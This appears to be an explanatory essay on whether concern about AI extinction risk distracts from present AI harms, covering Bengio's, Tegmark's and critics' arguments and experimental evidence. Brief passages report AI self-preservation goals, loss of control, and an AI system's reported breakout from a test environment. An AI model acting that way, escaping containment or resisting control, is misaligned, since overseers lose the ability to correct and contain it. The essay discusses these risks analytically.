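# Present Harms and Catastrophic Risks from AI: Why Yoshua Bengio and Others Reject the Choice Between Them

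## The distraction argument and the charge of false dichotomy

The distraction argument is the claim that, in public debate, attention to the chance of artificial intelligence (AI) causing human extinction reduces attention to the harm AI systems already do. People who make the argument usually advise talking less about extinction. It spread in 2023, when several of the field's best-known scientists began to warn publicly of extinction. Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, were among those who answered that the argument is a false dichotomy, because a society can deal with both dangers.

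"Present harms" here means damage AI systems already do, such as discrimination, wrongful automated decisions, surveillance and disinformation. In June 2023, the news site Context cited the well-documented racial bias in facial recognition systems, which the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had found more than five years earlier. Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large harm from AI, including mass death and the collapse of democracy or human rights. It includes existential risk, the chance that AI ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.

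Writers on both sides blur the distinction between catastrophic and existential risk. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, note that an article by Bengio appears to use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" as synonyms. The distinction matters because a good argument for worrying about an AI-assisted pandemic does not establish that we should worry about a machine escaping human control. Swoboda and colleagues describe two routes that discussions of extinction usually follow. In the first, people misuse AI or have accidents with it. Researchers have shown, for instance, that a system for designing medicines could generate thousands of candidate chemical weapons. In the second, an AI system pursues goals that clash with human interests, and people cannot stop it. Alignment, the effort to get AI systems to pursue what their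 makers, users or society intend, is meant as a safeguard against the second outcome.

Two overlapping research fields address these worries. AI ethics focuses on justice and present harms, and AI safety on making systems reliable and controllable, including systems that do not exist yet. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) objects to labelling the two sets of concerns "short term" and "long term", because bias and inequality will persist for the foreseeable future, while an AI system beyond human control might do serious damage within a decade.

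### The warnings of 2023

The quarrel became public with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter of 22 March. The institute, a non-profit whose president is Tegmark, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Bengio and Elon Musk both signed it. The body of the letter never mentions extinction. It asks whether people should let machines flood their information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, build minds that might replace humans, and risk losing control of civilization. Its demands include outside audits and legal liability for harm that AI causes. Its first footnote cites a 2021 paper by Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender, both of whom became prominent critics of the extinction warnings. Bristow and colleagues report that other researchers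 working on the societal risks of AI still accused the letter of dwelling on speculative dangers and disregarding harms that the industry was already causing.

In early May Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, left Google to warn about the technology. Within two weeks Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), both professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, urged readers to recognise science fiction "dressed up as science" and to attend to today's problems.

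On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, which states in a single sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. A short preamble acknowledges many "important and urgent risks from AI" and explains that the most severe ones are hard to raise. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, also named malicious use and misinformation as immediate risks in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. The critics, however, attacked the sentence that the signatories had endorsed, which mentions only extinction.

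### What the critics objected to

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) responded the same day in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, objecting to the word "priority". They argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important, and that most signatories probably thought runaway AI was some way off and would need a scientific advance that nobody could predict. Present systems, they argued, were already doing concentrated harm, which people could start reducing without waiting for a breakthrough. They added that if the signatories really believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centres.

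Much of the criticism was about power. Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, had organised protests inside Google against a military contract. In a Fast Company interview from the week of Hinton's departure (*Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*), she said that talk of thinking machines draws attention away from the handful of corporations that decide what gets built and whom it serves. Hinton had told CNN that Gebru's concerns were less "existentially serious" than his own. Whittaker found this stunning because, in her view, the people who bear the present harms have every reason to call them existential. A month later, Meyer (2023) reported from Berlin in *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized* that Whittaker suspected an attempt to divert the world's attention. In a tweet that the Columbia Journalism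 Review quoted, Bender more bluntly accused "AI bros" of pointing at a monster so that nobody would look at their data theft and energy use.

The journal *Nature* endorsed the argument in an editorial at the end of June. Swoboda and colleagues find two reasons in it. The first is that doomsday talk feeds a race between nations to develop AI, which brings technology companies investment, weakens calls for regulation and makes conflict with AI-powered weapons more likely. The second is that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion and exclude other perspectives. Lazar and colleagues had raised a similar worry in May, that the rules industry leaders were proposing against rogue AI would entrench those leaders.

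Corporate interests appear on both sides of this argument, though. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, also told people to concentrate on current problems. The fullest statement of the distraction argument is *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in the magazine *Noema* by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues. One of them is a vice president at Google, two others are core members of Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded, and another holds a research chair there. Richards and colleagues accuse nobody of bad faith, and write that most of the researchers raising the alarm are sincere but have not considered the effects of their declarations.

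The *Noema* essay adds an explanation of how the distraction would happen. Governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many risks, and funders have to choose. Attention is also limited, and people take cues from one another about where to direct it, so public discussion tends to concentrate on a few subjects. A danger as dramatic as extinction will therefore draw the attention of regulators and researchers, whatever its probability. Richards and colleagues do not want research on extinction to stop. They object only to ranking the risk alongside climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

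The argument continued in 2025, when *Are AI existential risks real*, a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, welcomed policymakers' move away from existential risk at that year's Paris AI summit. It argued that resources were getting scarcer and that most time and energy should go to more urgent problems, though it granted that somebody would eventually have to face the larger threat. Part of its case is now out of date. It held that progress was slowing and saw "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research at the level of an ordinary technician, but agents now do a growing share of the research at the leading laboratories. Scarce resources are still a reason to set priorities, but a ranking that put extinction low because it seemed remote needs a new justification.

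### The argument in four premises

With the accusations about motive set aside, the critics' common reasoning comes to this:

1. Attention and money for AI problems are limited.
2. Talk of extinction takes a share of them.
3. That share would otherwise go to present harms.
4. Present harms deserve it more.

Conclusion: people should talk less about extinction.

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument differently. In their version, talk of extinction distracts from present harms because it raises hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates while they push for self-regulation, lets companies frame discussion around the future, and turns legislators toward future systems. They judge most of these claims unsupported, although they allow that some distraction could occur. (Risto Uuk, the paper's second author, works at the Future of Life Institute.) Their reconstruction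 is closer to the reasons *Nature* gave, but it concludes only that distraction happens. Advice to talk less about extinction also depends on judging that present harms deserve the attention more.

Hardly anyone disputes that attention and money are limited. But the distraction argument also assumes that what goes to extinction risk would otherwise go to AI's present harms. That premise is much less certain, and critics seldom argue for it. Richards and colleagues warn that a focus on extinction would draw attention from workers' jobs and biased decision-making, and also from climate change, nuclear war and migration crises. These two warnings are in tension, because an hour that a minister takes from climate policy is not taken from work on biased algorithms. If most of the attention to extinction comes from issues outside AI, AI's present harms lose little.

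The two sides disagree most about the ranking in the last premise. Richards and colleagues argue that the case for giving extinction priority resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the penalty for wrongly disbelieving is infinite. If the importance of an outcome is its harm multiplied by its probability, an infinite harm with any probability above zero outweighs every other problem. They are right that such a calculation cannot set priorities, but the case for caution does not require an infinite harm. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, a large number that can be compared with others. The dispute then depends on the probability, and Bristow and colleagues say that how likely people think an uncontrollable AI is may arguably be a root difference between the camps. The camps also differ in their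 values, since one tends to count everyone's interests, including those of future generations, and the other gives more weight to people who already carry the heaviest burdens.

Some of the critics' complaints do not depend on these premises. If talk of extinction speeds up an arms race, or helps large companies write rules that shut out their rivals, it does damage even if there is enough attention for both present harms and catastrophic risks.

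### Contradiction, incompatibility and competition

A false dichotomy presents two options as the only ones, or as mutually exclusive, when they are not. In the dispute over AI, critics can make this charge against three different claims, which people often confuse.

The claims that AI harms people now and that it may one day cause extinction can both be true, or both be false. Some of the rhetoric makes them seem contradictory, since one side describes systems that blunder and the other describes systems that outwit everybody. But proof that a hiring program discriminates doesn't show whether a later system will escape control.

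The claim that nobody can work on both present harms and catastrophic risks is also false. A parliament can pass a law on deepfakes and a law on testing the most powerful models in the same session.

The remaining claim, competition, is that both aims can go ahead, but more money, time or attention for one leaves less for the other. A household that pays for both rent and food still eats worse when the rent goes up. Completely refuting the claims of contradiction and incompatibility therefore doesn't refute the claim of competition.

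The earliest replies did not always distinguish the claim that people cannot worry about both kinds of risk from the claim that the two compete for attention. In *Nature and the Machines*, Price and Connelly (2023), who have both directed research on existential risk at Cambridge, answered the *Nature* editorial. They wrote that the critics seem to assume "absurdly" that people cannot worry about two things at the same time, as if they had to stop walking to chew gum. This is a fair reply to the editorial's headline, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", but not to most of the other critics. Lazar and colleagues wanted extreme risks to be part of the conversation without dominating it, and Brookings wanted research on alignment to continue. Richards and colleagues raised the objection themselves, asking why everyone should not simply agree to make all the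 risks a priority, and answered that attention is finite. These critics argue that the risks compete for attention, which Price and Connelly's remark does not address.

How much the two aims compete depends on whether total resources are fixed. If a regulator has ten inspectors working on present harms and moves three to catastrophic risk, seven remain on present harms. If alarm about catastrophe instead persuades the legislature to fund five more inspectors, and three of the fifteen work on catastrophic risk, twelve work on present harms. If each unit of effort on catastrophic risk enlarges the whole budget by *g* units, the effort left for present harms changes by *g* − 1. The distraction argument therefore holds only if *g* is below one. Showing that attention is finite does not establish this, because a finite budget can still grow.

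The same work can also reduce both dangers, but Richards and colleagues claim an asymmetry here. Giving priority to extinction may impair work on known harms, they write, but "the converse is not true." Scarcity alone cannot support this claim, since time spent on either problem is time unavailable for the other. Their better support is that particular measures against extinction may impede work on present harms. Limits on the open release of AI models make sense against a system that might spread beyond human control, but they may also hamper efforts to make AI transparent or to prevent monopolies. Swoboda and colleagues, who reject most of the distraction argument, give a similar example. Someone worried about current systems may want to spend money on removing bias and toxicity from training data, which on certain views of existential risk would do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

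## What Bengio, Tegmark and others reply

Bengio answered the distraction argument in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, published on 24 June 2023, shortly before *Nature* endorsed the argument. The post is a dialogue in which someone who sees no reason to worry about superhuman AI asks 22 questions and someone who is worried answers them. In question 16, the skeptic makes the distraction argument and adds that marginalized people who speak about AI's current harms are likely to lose attention too.

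Bengio calls this "a very important point". He had worked on those harms for years with social scientists and philosophers, and had taken part in the Montreal Declaration, a statement of principles for the responsible development of AI. His preamble mentions discrimination, and the concentration of expertise and capital in a small group, largely white men from the richest countries. His career is evidence that one person can take both dangers seriously, though the two could still compete, even for one researcher's time.

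### Answer 16, claim by claim

Bengio first denies that people have to choose. He asks whether they should ignore future sea-level rise because climate change is already causing droughts. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a present harm makes a later one irrelevant. But droughts and rising seas share a cause, so cutting emissions helps with both. The two sides dispute, among other things, whether biased hiring software and a machine beyond human control also share a cause, and Bengio assumes that they do when he makes the comparison. Climate scientists can also model how far the sea will rise, whereas Bengio concedes that he cannot simulate future AI research in that way.

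Bengio made that concession to the journalist Garrison Lovely in an autumn 2023 interview, which Lovely released the next year in Obsolete as *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*. There he used a closer comparison, between preventing climate change and adapting to it. He said a society has to do both because neither solves the whole problem. The two do compete, since a city that builds a sea wall has less money for clean power, but few people conclude that it should give up on either. The comparison therefore rules out an exclusive choice but leaves open how to divide the budget.

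Lovely had worded the objection carefully, as a claim that the two concerns exclude each other "to some degree". Bengio called it a false argument, and not an honest one. He said that people want progress, safety and democracy, and that it would be stupid to choose one "completely at the expense of the other". (His *TIME* essay with Daniel Privitera that November names the same three goals in its title, *How We Can Have AI Progress Without Sacrificing Safety or Democracy*.) But few of the critics had proposed choosing one completely. His answer in the FAQ was fairer to them, since it granted that the objection was important.

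Bengio next claims in the FAQ that all AI risks call for much more governance, monitoring and regulation, with human rights and democracy at the centre. He takes democracy to mean power for the people instead of "power concentration in a few hands", so he shares the worry about corporate power that Whittaker and other critics raised.

He then claims that alarm about extinction was already helping. Media attention had sped up political discussion of AI rules, he wrote, and this was doing more for the cause of addressing current harms than any earlier attempt. If he is right, work on catastrophic risk attracts more attention and effort than it uses, and work on present harms benefits. This directly answers the claim that the two compete, and it can be tested. However, his evidence in June 2023 was thin. He cited recent declarations by Joe Biden and Rishi Sunak, but declarations alone do not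 fund enforcement.

Bengio also thinks that present harms and catastrophic risks require many of the same technical and political measures, such as audits, oversight and tests for potential harm. If he is right, efforts to address them compete much less, because the same auditor can work on both. He regards many present harms as failures of alignment, too. People build AI systems, and the corporations around them, with goals that may not match society's needs, and the results include discrimination and concentrated power.

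### Democracy as part of the catastrophe

Bengio's preamble uses the wider sense of catastrophe, which includes severe damage to human rights and democracy. In that sense, present and catastrophic harms partly overlap. AI-written propaganda is a present harm, and if it destroys a democracy, it is also a catastrophe. But the critics were objecting to talk of extinction, and a regulator who accepts the wider definition still has to decide how much to spend on the chance that a machine escapes control.

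In answer 18 Bengio ties present harms more closely to catastrophic risk. The question is whether fear of extinction might help an authoritarian government justify total surveillance, with a camera around every neck. He replies that reducing existential risk requires protecting democracy. Authoritarian rulers, he argues, care first about their own power, lack checks and balances, and can convince themselves that their clique will escape any accident. Disinformation that weakens democracies today therefore makes a later catastrophe more likely. His remedies include punishing the counterfeiting of human identities as severely as that of money, labelling machine-made content, and requiring people to register in person for accounts that let them act online.

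Price and Connelly similarly write that if algorithms designed to addict people to their devices contribute to a mental health crisis, a society will find every other threat harder to handle.

This reply is stronger than the observation that people can do two things at once, because it makes work on one danger part of the work on the other. But nobody has measured how strong these links are. Many of the companies in what Bengio calls a dangerous race are American, so democratic government has not yet been enough to make them cautious. At least one of his remedies for both dangers, registration in person, could itself cause a present harm, and it would alarm many people who already object to surveillance.

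### The request to stop talking

In July 2024, Bengio wrote in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that people had asked him to stop talking about catastrophic risks because the subject would "suck all the air out of the room". He found the request strange, since a democracy holds many discussions at once. He compared it to telling campaigners to keep quiet about climate change for fear of harming the discussion of child labour.

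The comparison fairly shows that a worry about crowding out is rarely enough reason to ask people to be silent about a danger they believe in. It is weaker evidence about competition than his climate examples, because child labour and climate change have different causes and involve mostly different ministries, experts and laws. The critics are concerned about crowding out because the same few people deal with both present harms and catastrophic risks from AI. The officials who write rules for facial recognition may also have to write the rules for testing the most powerful models, and a newspaper's one AI reporter covers both.

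Bengio says he would understand the wish to keep noise out of public debate if the people asking for his silence had a strong argument that catastrophe was impossible. This concedes more than he seems to intend, because talk of an impossible catastrophe could be undesirable noise only if it took up attention. Bengio therefore accepts that attention is limited and that discussing extinction uses some of it. He disagrees with the critics about whether the subject is worth that attention.

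He gives three reasons why it is. A superhuman AI might acquire a goal of preserving itself, most simply because a person gave it one. The stakes are high enough to demand attention even if the probability is low. And the danger may be only a few years away, according to credible people inside the leading laboratories, while laws and treaties take longer. Events have strengthened the argument about timing. At a United Nations briefing in July 2026, Bengio said that AI already wrote the vast majority of the code for its own next generation, although he took no position on how much this would speed up AI development.

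He ends with an appeal to everyone who wants effective regulation to unite against the technology lobby instead of fighting one another.

### How improbable is improbable enough?

Somebody could think an AI catastrophe is possible and still rank it well below discrimination or wrongful arrests. Question 17 of the FAQ presents a similar objection, that distant or hard-to-model risks should count for much less, and that extinction is so uncertain that policy should ignore it. Bengio agrees that uncertainty should reduce a risk's weight, and says this is one reason he cares so much about present harms, but he argues that the size of the harm has to count too. He also distinguishes unlikely scenarios from uncertain ones, and says that when a scenario is broadly plausible and only its details are unclear, the sensible response is to study the details.

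The FAQ includes a formula for readers who want to put numbers on their disagreement. It uses four statements, all of which assume that society and regulation stay as they are:

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI that a midsize company can afford.
- B: if so, somebody will deliberately give such a system a catastrophic goal.
- C: if A is true, somebody will instruct such a system in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
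- D: if B or C happens, existing defences will protect us.

The risk of catastrophe is then roughly

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, treating them as independent. A reader who gives all four statements a probability of one half gets about 19 percent. A reader who gives A, B and C one in ten, and D nine in ten, gets about 0.2 percent. These readers could agree about every present harm and still differ a hundredfold in their estimates of catastrophe. Even the lower estimate would mean some 15 million expected deaths if the catastrophe killed everybody, so the sceptical reader has a reason to pay attention to the risk, though not necessarily to put it first.

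In the 2024 post, Bengio answers the comparison with Pascal's wager by citing a survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction-level harm at 5 percent. That is far above the tiny probabilities that make the wager absurd. He trusts the estimate about as much as he trusts economists' long-term forecasts, and says it could not determine policy by itself.

Price and Connelly argue from safety engineering that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms follow this rule when they run heart tests on many healthy people with mild chest pain in order to miss very few heart attacks. NASA broke it in January 1986, when it launched the space shuttle *Challenger* in freezing weather. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the shuttle's booster seals, had advised against the launch. NASA officials objected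 to the advice, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and seven people died. NASA's management had aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, but the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman consulted estimated the rate at nearer one in 100.

Price and Connelly propose commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in ten million flights as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI. The 5 percent from Bengio's survey is 500,000 times higher. The comparison is loose, since one number is a rate per flight and the other is an opinion about a single event, but no plausible correction would close a gap that large.

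Their case works well against *Nature*, which had dismissed warnings from leading scientists as "fearmongering" without assembling comparable expertise on the other side. Price and Connelly admit that the parallel with *Challenger* is imperfect, because the Thiokol engineers had designed the seals they were worried about, whereas AI researchers are predicting the behaviour of machines that nobody has built. They do not discuss the fact that in an emergency room that tests every chest pain, a nurse still has to decide who waits. The rule against ignoring a danger is sound, but it does not settle which dangers to address first.

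### Tegmark's asteroid

Tegmark (2023) published *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* in *TIME* in April 2023. The essay takes its central comparison from a film in which politicians and the media dismiss an approaching comet. Tegmark lists more than a dozen harms that AI can do before it threatens extinction, including bias, mass surveillance, job losses and damage to democracy, and writes, "I support more focus on all of them." But he argues that refusing to discuss superintelligence because it distracts from these harms would be like refusing to discuss an inbound asteroid because it distracts from climate change.

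Astronomers who find an asteroid can photograph it, calculate its orbit and refine the odds of a collision every night. For superintelligent AI, Tegmark cites a survey in which, by his account, half of AI researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction. That is a reason for concern, but the answers are judgements about something that does not exist yet, and a critic who doubts that superintelligence is coming will not accept the analogy. Tegmark can show only that if the danger is real and near, the fact that it distracts people is no reason to keep quiet about it.

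Tegmark then adds that if superintelligence causes extinction in the coming decades, "all other risks will stop mattering". He wants work on both dangers, but he reverses the ranking and clearly puts extinction first.

The remark supports that ranking less than it appears to. Suppose the chance of extinction is 10 percent. Work against discrimination still has its full benefit in the other 90 percent of futures, and in the rest it helps people until extinction. The risk therefore reduces the value of that work by at most a tenth. Preventing extinction can still deserve priority, but the reason is how likely extinction is and how much it would destroy.

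In May 2024 Tegmark made the accusation of distraction against the industry. According to the Future of Life Institute's newsletter *Notes on the AI Seoul Summit*, he told *The Guardian* at the summit that large technology companies were drawing attention away from existential risk to delay meaningful regulation, much as tobacco companies had done for decades. He added that governments need to address both ongoing harms and escalating risks, and that they can do so.

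This accusation relies on the critics' own premise that attention is limited, so Tegmark cannot consistently deny that talk of extinction may distract people too. He can still defend the accusation, because he is accusing lobbyists of delaying laws. Delay hurts people worried about either danger, and researchers who study biased algorithms do not cause it. Tegmark's account fits Clegg's advice at Meta to concentrate on current problems, but not the decision of some chief executives to sign the extinction statement in 2023.

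*The AI distraction machine* (Mulgan, 2026) offers an explanation that covers both kinds of company. Geoff Mulgan, a British writer on public policy, argues that technology leaders talk endlessly about AI risk while preventing anyone from acting on it. They set up university ethics centres and promote research on the safety of large models, nearly always as a substitute for legislation. If Mulgan is right, companies can use either concern to distract people from binding law.

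Tegmark and at least one prominent sceptic, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, now agree on part of the remedy. In an October 2026 debate, described in *Etzioni on AI* (Etzioni, 2026), they disagreed over whether an OpenAI system's breakout from its closed test environment that summer was rogue AI or human error. But they agreed that corporate self-regulation will not work and that AI systems should get only the access they need.

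### Bengio in 2025 and 2026

In recent speeches, Bengio has sorted the dangers by how they arise instead of when. At the UN Security Council's debate *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* on 24 September 2025, he described three risks: the concentration of power, malicious use, and misalignment, which at its extreme means losing control of AI. Each has present and future forms. His examples of malicious use included cyberattacks, which were already happening, and help with biological weapons. For misalignment, he cited chatbots that had contributed to endangering people in a mental health crisis, as well as systems that might one day operate irreversibly outside anyone's control. He asked the Council to act on all these risks together.

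An advantage of this scheme is that a government that adopted it would have no separate department for the distant future. But Bengio also mentioned deepfakes under misalignment, where they fit poorly. A program that fakes a video on request is doing what its user wants, so the failure lies with the user or the company that released it. The scheme also depends on the chatbot and the uncontrollable system having the same underlying fault, and grouping them together doesn't prove that they do.

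In 2026 Bengio became co-chair of a United Nations scientific panel on AI with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who has spent her career on disinformation. *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (Kawamori, 2026) quotes Ressa on an "information Armageddon" and reports Bengio's statement that science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, on its own or through malicious users. When they presented the panel's first report at the United Nations in July, Bengio moved within a few sentences from human rights and the environment to cyberattacks, biological risks and disinformation, and said the world needed to tackle all of these issues.

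The panel's 40 members, from 37 countries, wrote the report in about a month and a half. The report is good evidence that people with very different worries can work together and agree on the facts. But the panel's mandate excludes policy recommendations, a limit that Bengio and Ressa defended at the briefing as a way to keep politics out of the science. Governments have to decide whether the next ten inspectors should look for biased algorithms or for signs that a model could escape control, so the panel's members never had to settle that question.

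## Whether concern about catastrophe crowds out present harms

Suppose a legislature holds 40 hours of hearings on AI in one year, all of them on present harms. Scientists then warn of extinction, and the next year it holds 100 hours, half of them on catastrophe. The share of hearing time spent on present harms falls from 100 percent to 50 percent, but the amount rises from 40 hours to 50. If the legislature had kept to 40 hours and split them evenly, the time spent on present harms would have fallen to 20 hours.

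Hours matter more than shares because a committee needs a certain amount of time to hear witnesses and draft a law, whatever else is on its calendar. But comparing one year with the next can also mislead. Perhaps the arrival of ChatGPT would have led the legislature to spend 100 hours on present harms anyway. In that case the alarm took 50 hours away from present harms, even though they got more time than before. The dispute is over which of these cases is real, and settling it takes some idea of what would have happened without the alarm. Researchers can't observe that in a legislature, but they can run experiments that show an alarm to some people and not to others.

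### What extinction headlines do to readers

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists in Zurich, did this three times in 2024 for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance, and nobody took part twice.

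One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about immediate harms, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. In the first study, participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that this question mixed up probability and severity, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. In the third study, they asked all three questions.

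The extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction. On a five-point scale, ratings of AI's capability to cause it rose by 0.28 in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. The ratings of present harms moved like this:

| Rating of present harms | Study | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
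| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the chance of a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The adjustment corrects for testing many hypotheses at once, and researchers usually call a result statistically significant if the value is below 0.05. Six of the seven changes are in the opposite direction from what the distraction argument implies, though only one of those is statistically significant. Participants also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than extinction, and more likely to cause them, even after they had read about extinction.

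The fall of 0.42 in the impact rating only just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Impact is arguably the rating closest to what the critics fear, since a biased hiring program may look like a smaller matter to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. Study 3 did not find the same fall, though it was larger and its participants rated every statement instead of one picked at random. Its published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, which makes a true fall of more than about 0.2 unlikely among the people it sampled. However, they were all American, while half of Study 2's participants were British.

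A larger problem is that participants can rate both discrimination and extinction nine out of ten without choosing between them, whereas a minister has to divide limited time. Hoes and Gilardi also collected measures closer to a real choice by asking people to rank the risks against one another, sign a petition for responsible AI, say which AI policies they supported, and rate the importance of other social issues. But the main text of their article gives results only for capability, likelihood and impact, so its main finding does not cover support for policy.

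Five headlines are also limited exposure, and by 2024 the control group had lived through a year of news coverage about extinction. The experiments therefore measured how a little more alarm affected people who had already heard a lot of it, not how the alarm of 2023 affected editors, foundations or legislators.

Some readers overstated the result. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, grants that one worry sometimes distracts from another, but concludes from the experiments that for extinction this "simply is not true." Hoes was more careful, saying in the University of Zurich's announcement that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems.

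The experiments weaken one version of the distraction argument, in which people who hear about extinction stop caring about discrimination or misinformation. They offer less support for Bengio's claim that alarm increases the effort available for everything. For that to happen through public pressure, the alarm would have to move people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns centred on existential risk have not produced sustained mobilisation, because people avoid thinking about death and struggle to picture exponential growth or see how the risk involves them. Drawing on message tests with 1,063 people, they conclude that concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, talk of extinction does little either to distract the public or to move it to act. It could still have persuaded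 a few ministers to call a summit, which they can do without a mass movement.

### Did the alarm speed up regulation?

The second half of 2023 gave some support to Bengio's claim that alarm about catastrophe was speeding up regulation and helping efforts to address present harms. US politicians still appeared to be concerned about those harms. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and interference in elections.

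Swoboda and colleagues rely on a late 2023 review of five kinds of evidence: new policy, Google searches, the Twitter followings of prominent critics, grants, and the history of environmentalism. Most strikingly, Whittaker and Bender gained followers faster while extinction risk was in the news, perhaps because reporters covering the warnings needed someone to dispute them.

Grants for work on present harms also did not fall. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded to fight bias in AI, $570,000 over five years in 2021 (about $114,000 a year) and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023 (about $443,000 a year). In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on current harms. However, foundations plan months ahead, so the 2023 grants are weak evidence of whether money moved later.

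The search data are harder to interpret. In a statistical model of searches since January 2022, more interest in existential risk was associated with more interest in the Algorithmic Justice League and less in copyright, and most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The model assumes that no hidden cause drives several of these searches at once, which is hard to believe for the year after ChatGPT came out. Air pollution's share of deaths worldwide has fallen over three decades in which climate change became the dominant environmental concern, though it might have fallen faster if climate change had drawn less attention.

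All this evidence is old and none of it is strong, but it counts against a sudden collapse of interest in present harms. Swoboda and colleagues draw on much of the same material, so their paper is only partly independent. Their own contribution is to ask, for each effect that critics blame on talk of extinction, whether it exists, whether the talk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

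They agree that investment rose sharply, with funding for generative AI growing nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT, not talk of extinction, explains both the money and the fear. They argue that executives already dominated policy debates in other industries, usually by playing down risks, as tobacco companies did. They also doubt that AI companies steer discussion towards the future. Google's chief executive publicly called the biased output of its Gemini image generator "unacceptable", and whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop staff from reporting risks to regulators, which would make little sense if the company wanted more discussion of danger.

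Their best evidence about legislators comes from California. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed the bill aimed at catastrophic risk from the largest models. He objected that it might burden the state's AI companies and that it overlooked smaller, specialised systems that could prove just as dangerous. The failed bill still took up lawmakers' time. But if alarm about catastrophe had been overriding other concerns, it is hard to see why that bill failed while bills on present harms became law.

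The point about ChatGPT also weakens Bengio's argument, because if the product explains the investment, it may also explain the new laws. The British government's account of why it set up an institute for AI safety begins with ChatGPT. In the foreword to *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the responsible minister, Michelle Donelan, called the chatbot's release a "Sputnik moment". The extinction warning had some influence of its own, since Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated it to the European Parliament in September 2023. But nobody has separated its effect from that of a chatbot that millions of people were using. The gains could also be short-lived, as when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

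So Bengio's claim is plausible but unproven. The record is consistent with a legislature that went from 40 hours to 100, but it does not show who or what caused the increase.

### The case inside institutions

The critics have a stronger case about institutions, where choosing one subject often means leaving out another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a September 2026 review, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether the same holds for funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

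Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI, believe the idea is already locking in policy. They point to von der Leyen's speech, California's vetoed bill, and Bengio's appointment in 2024 to chair a working group on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They also say that the venture capitalists Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen, through their ties to Vice President JD Vance, helped make existential risk central to American policy. That is a strange example, because Andreessen has publicly ridiculed the extinction warnings. The other examples show that people worried about catastrophe have gained influence, but not that anyone working on present harms has lost it. Showing that requires an institution that used to cover a present harm and then stopped, and there are at least two.

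#### The British institute

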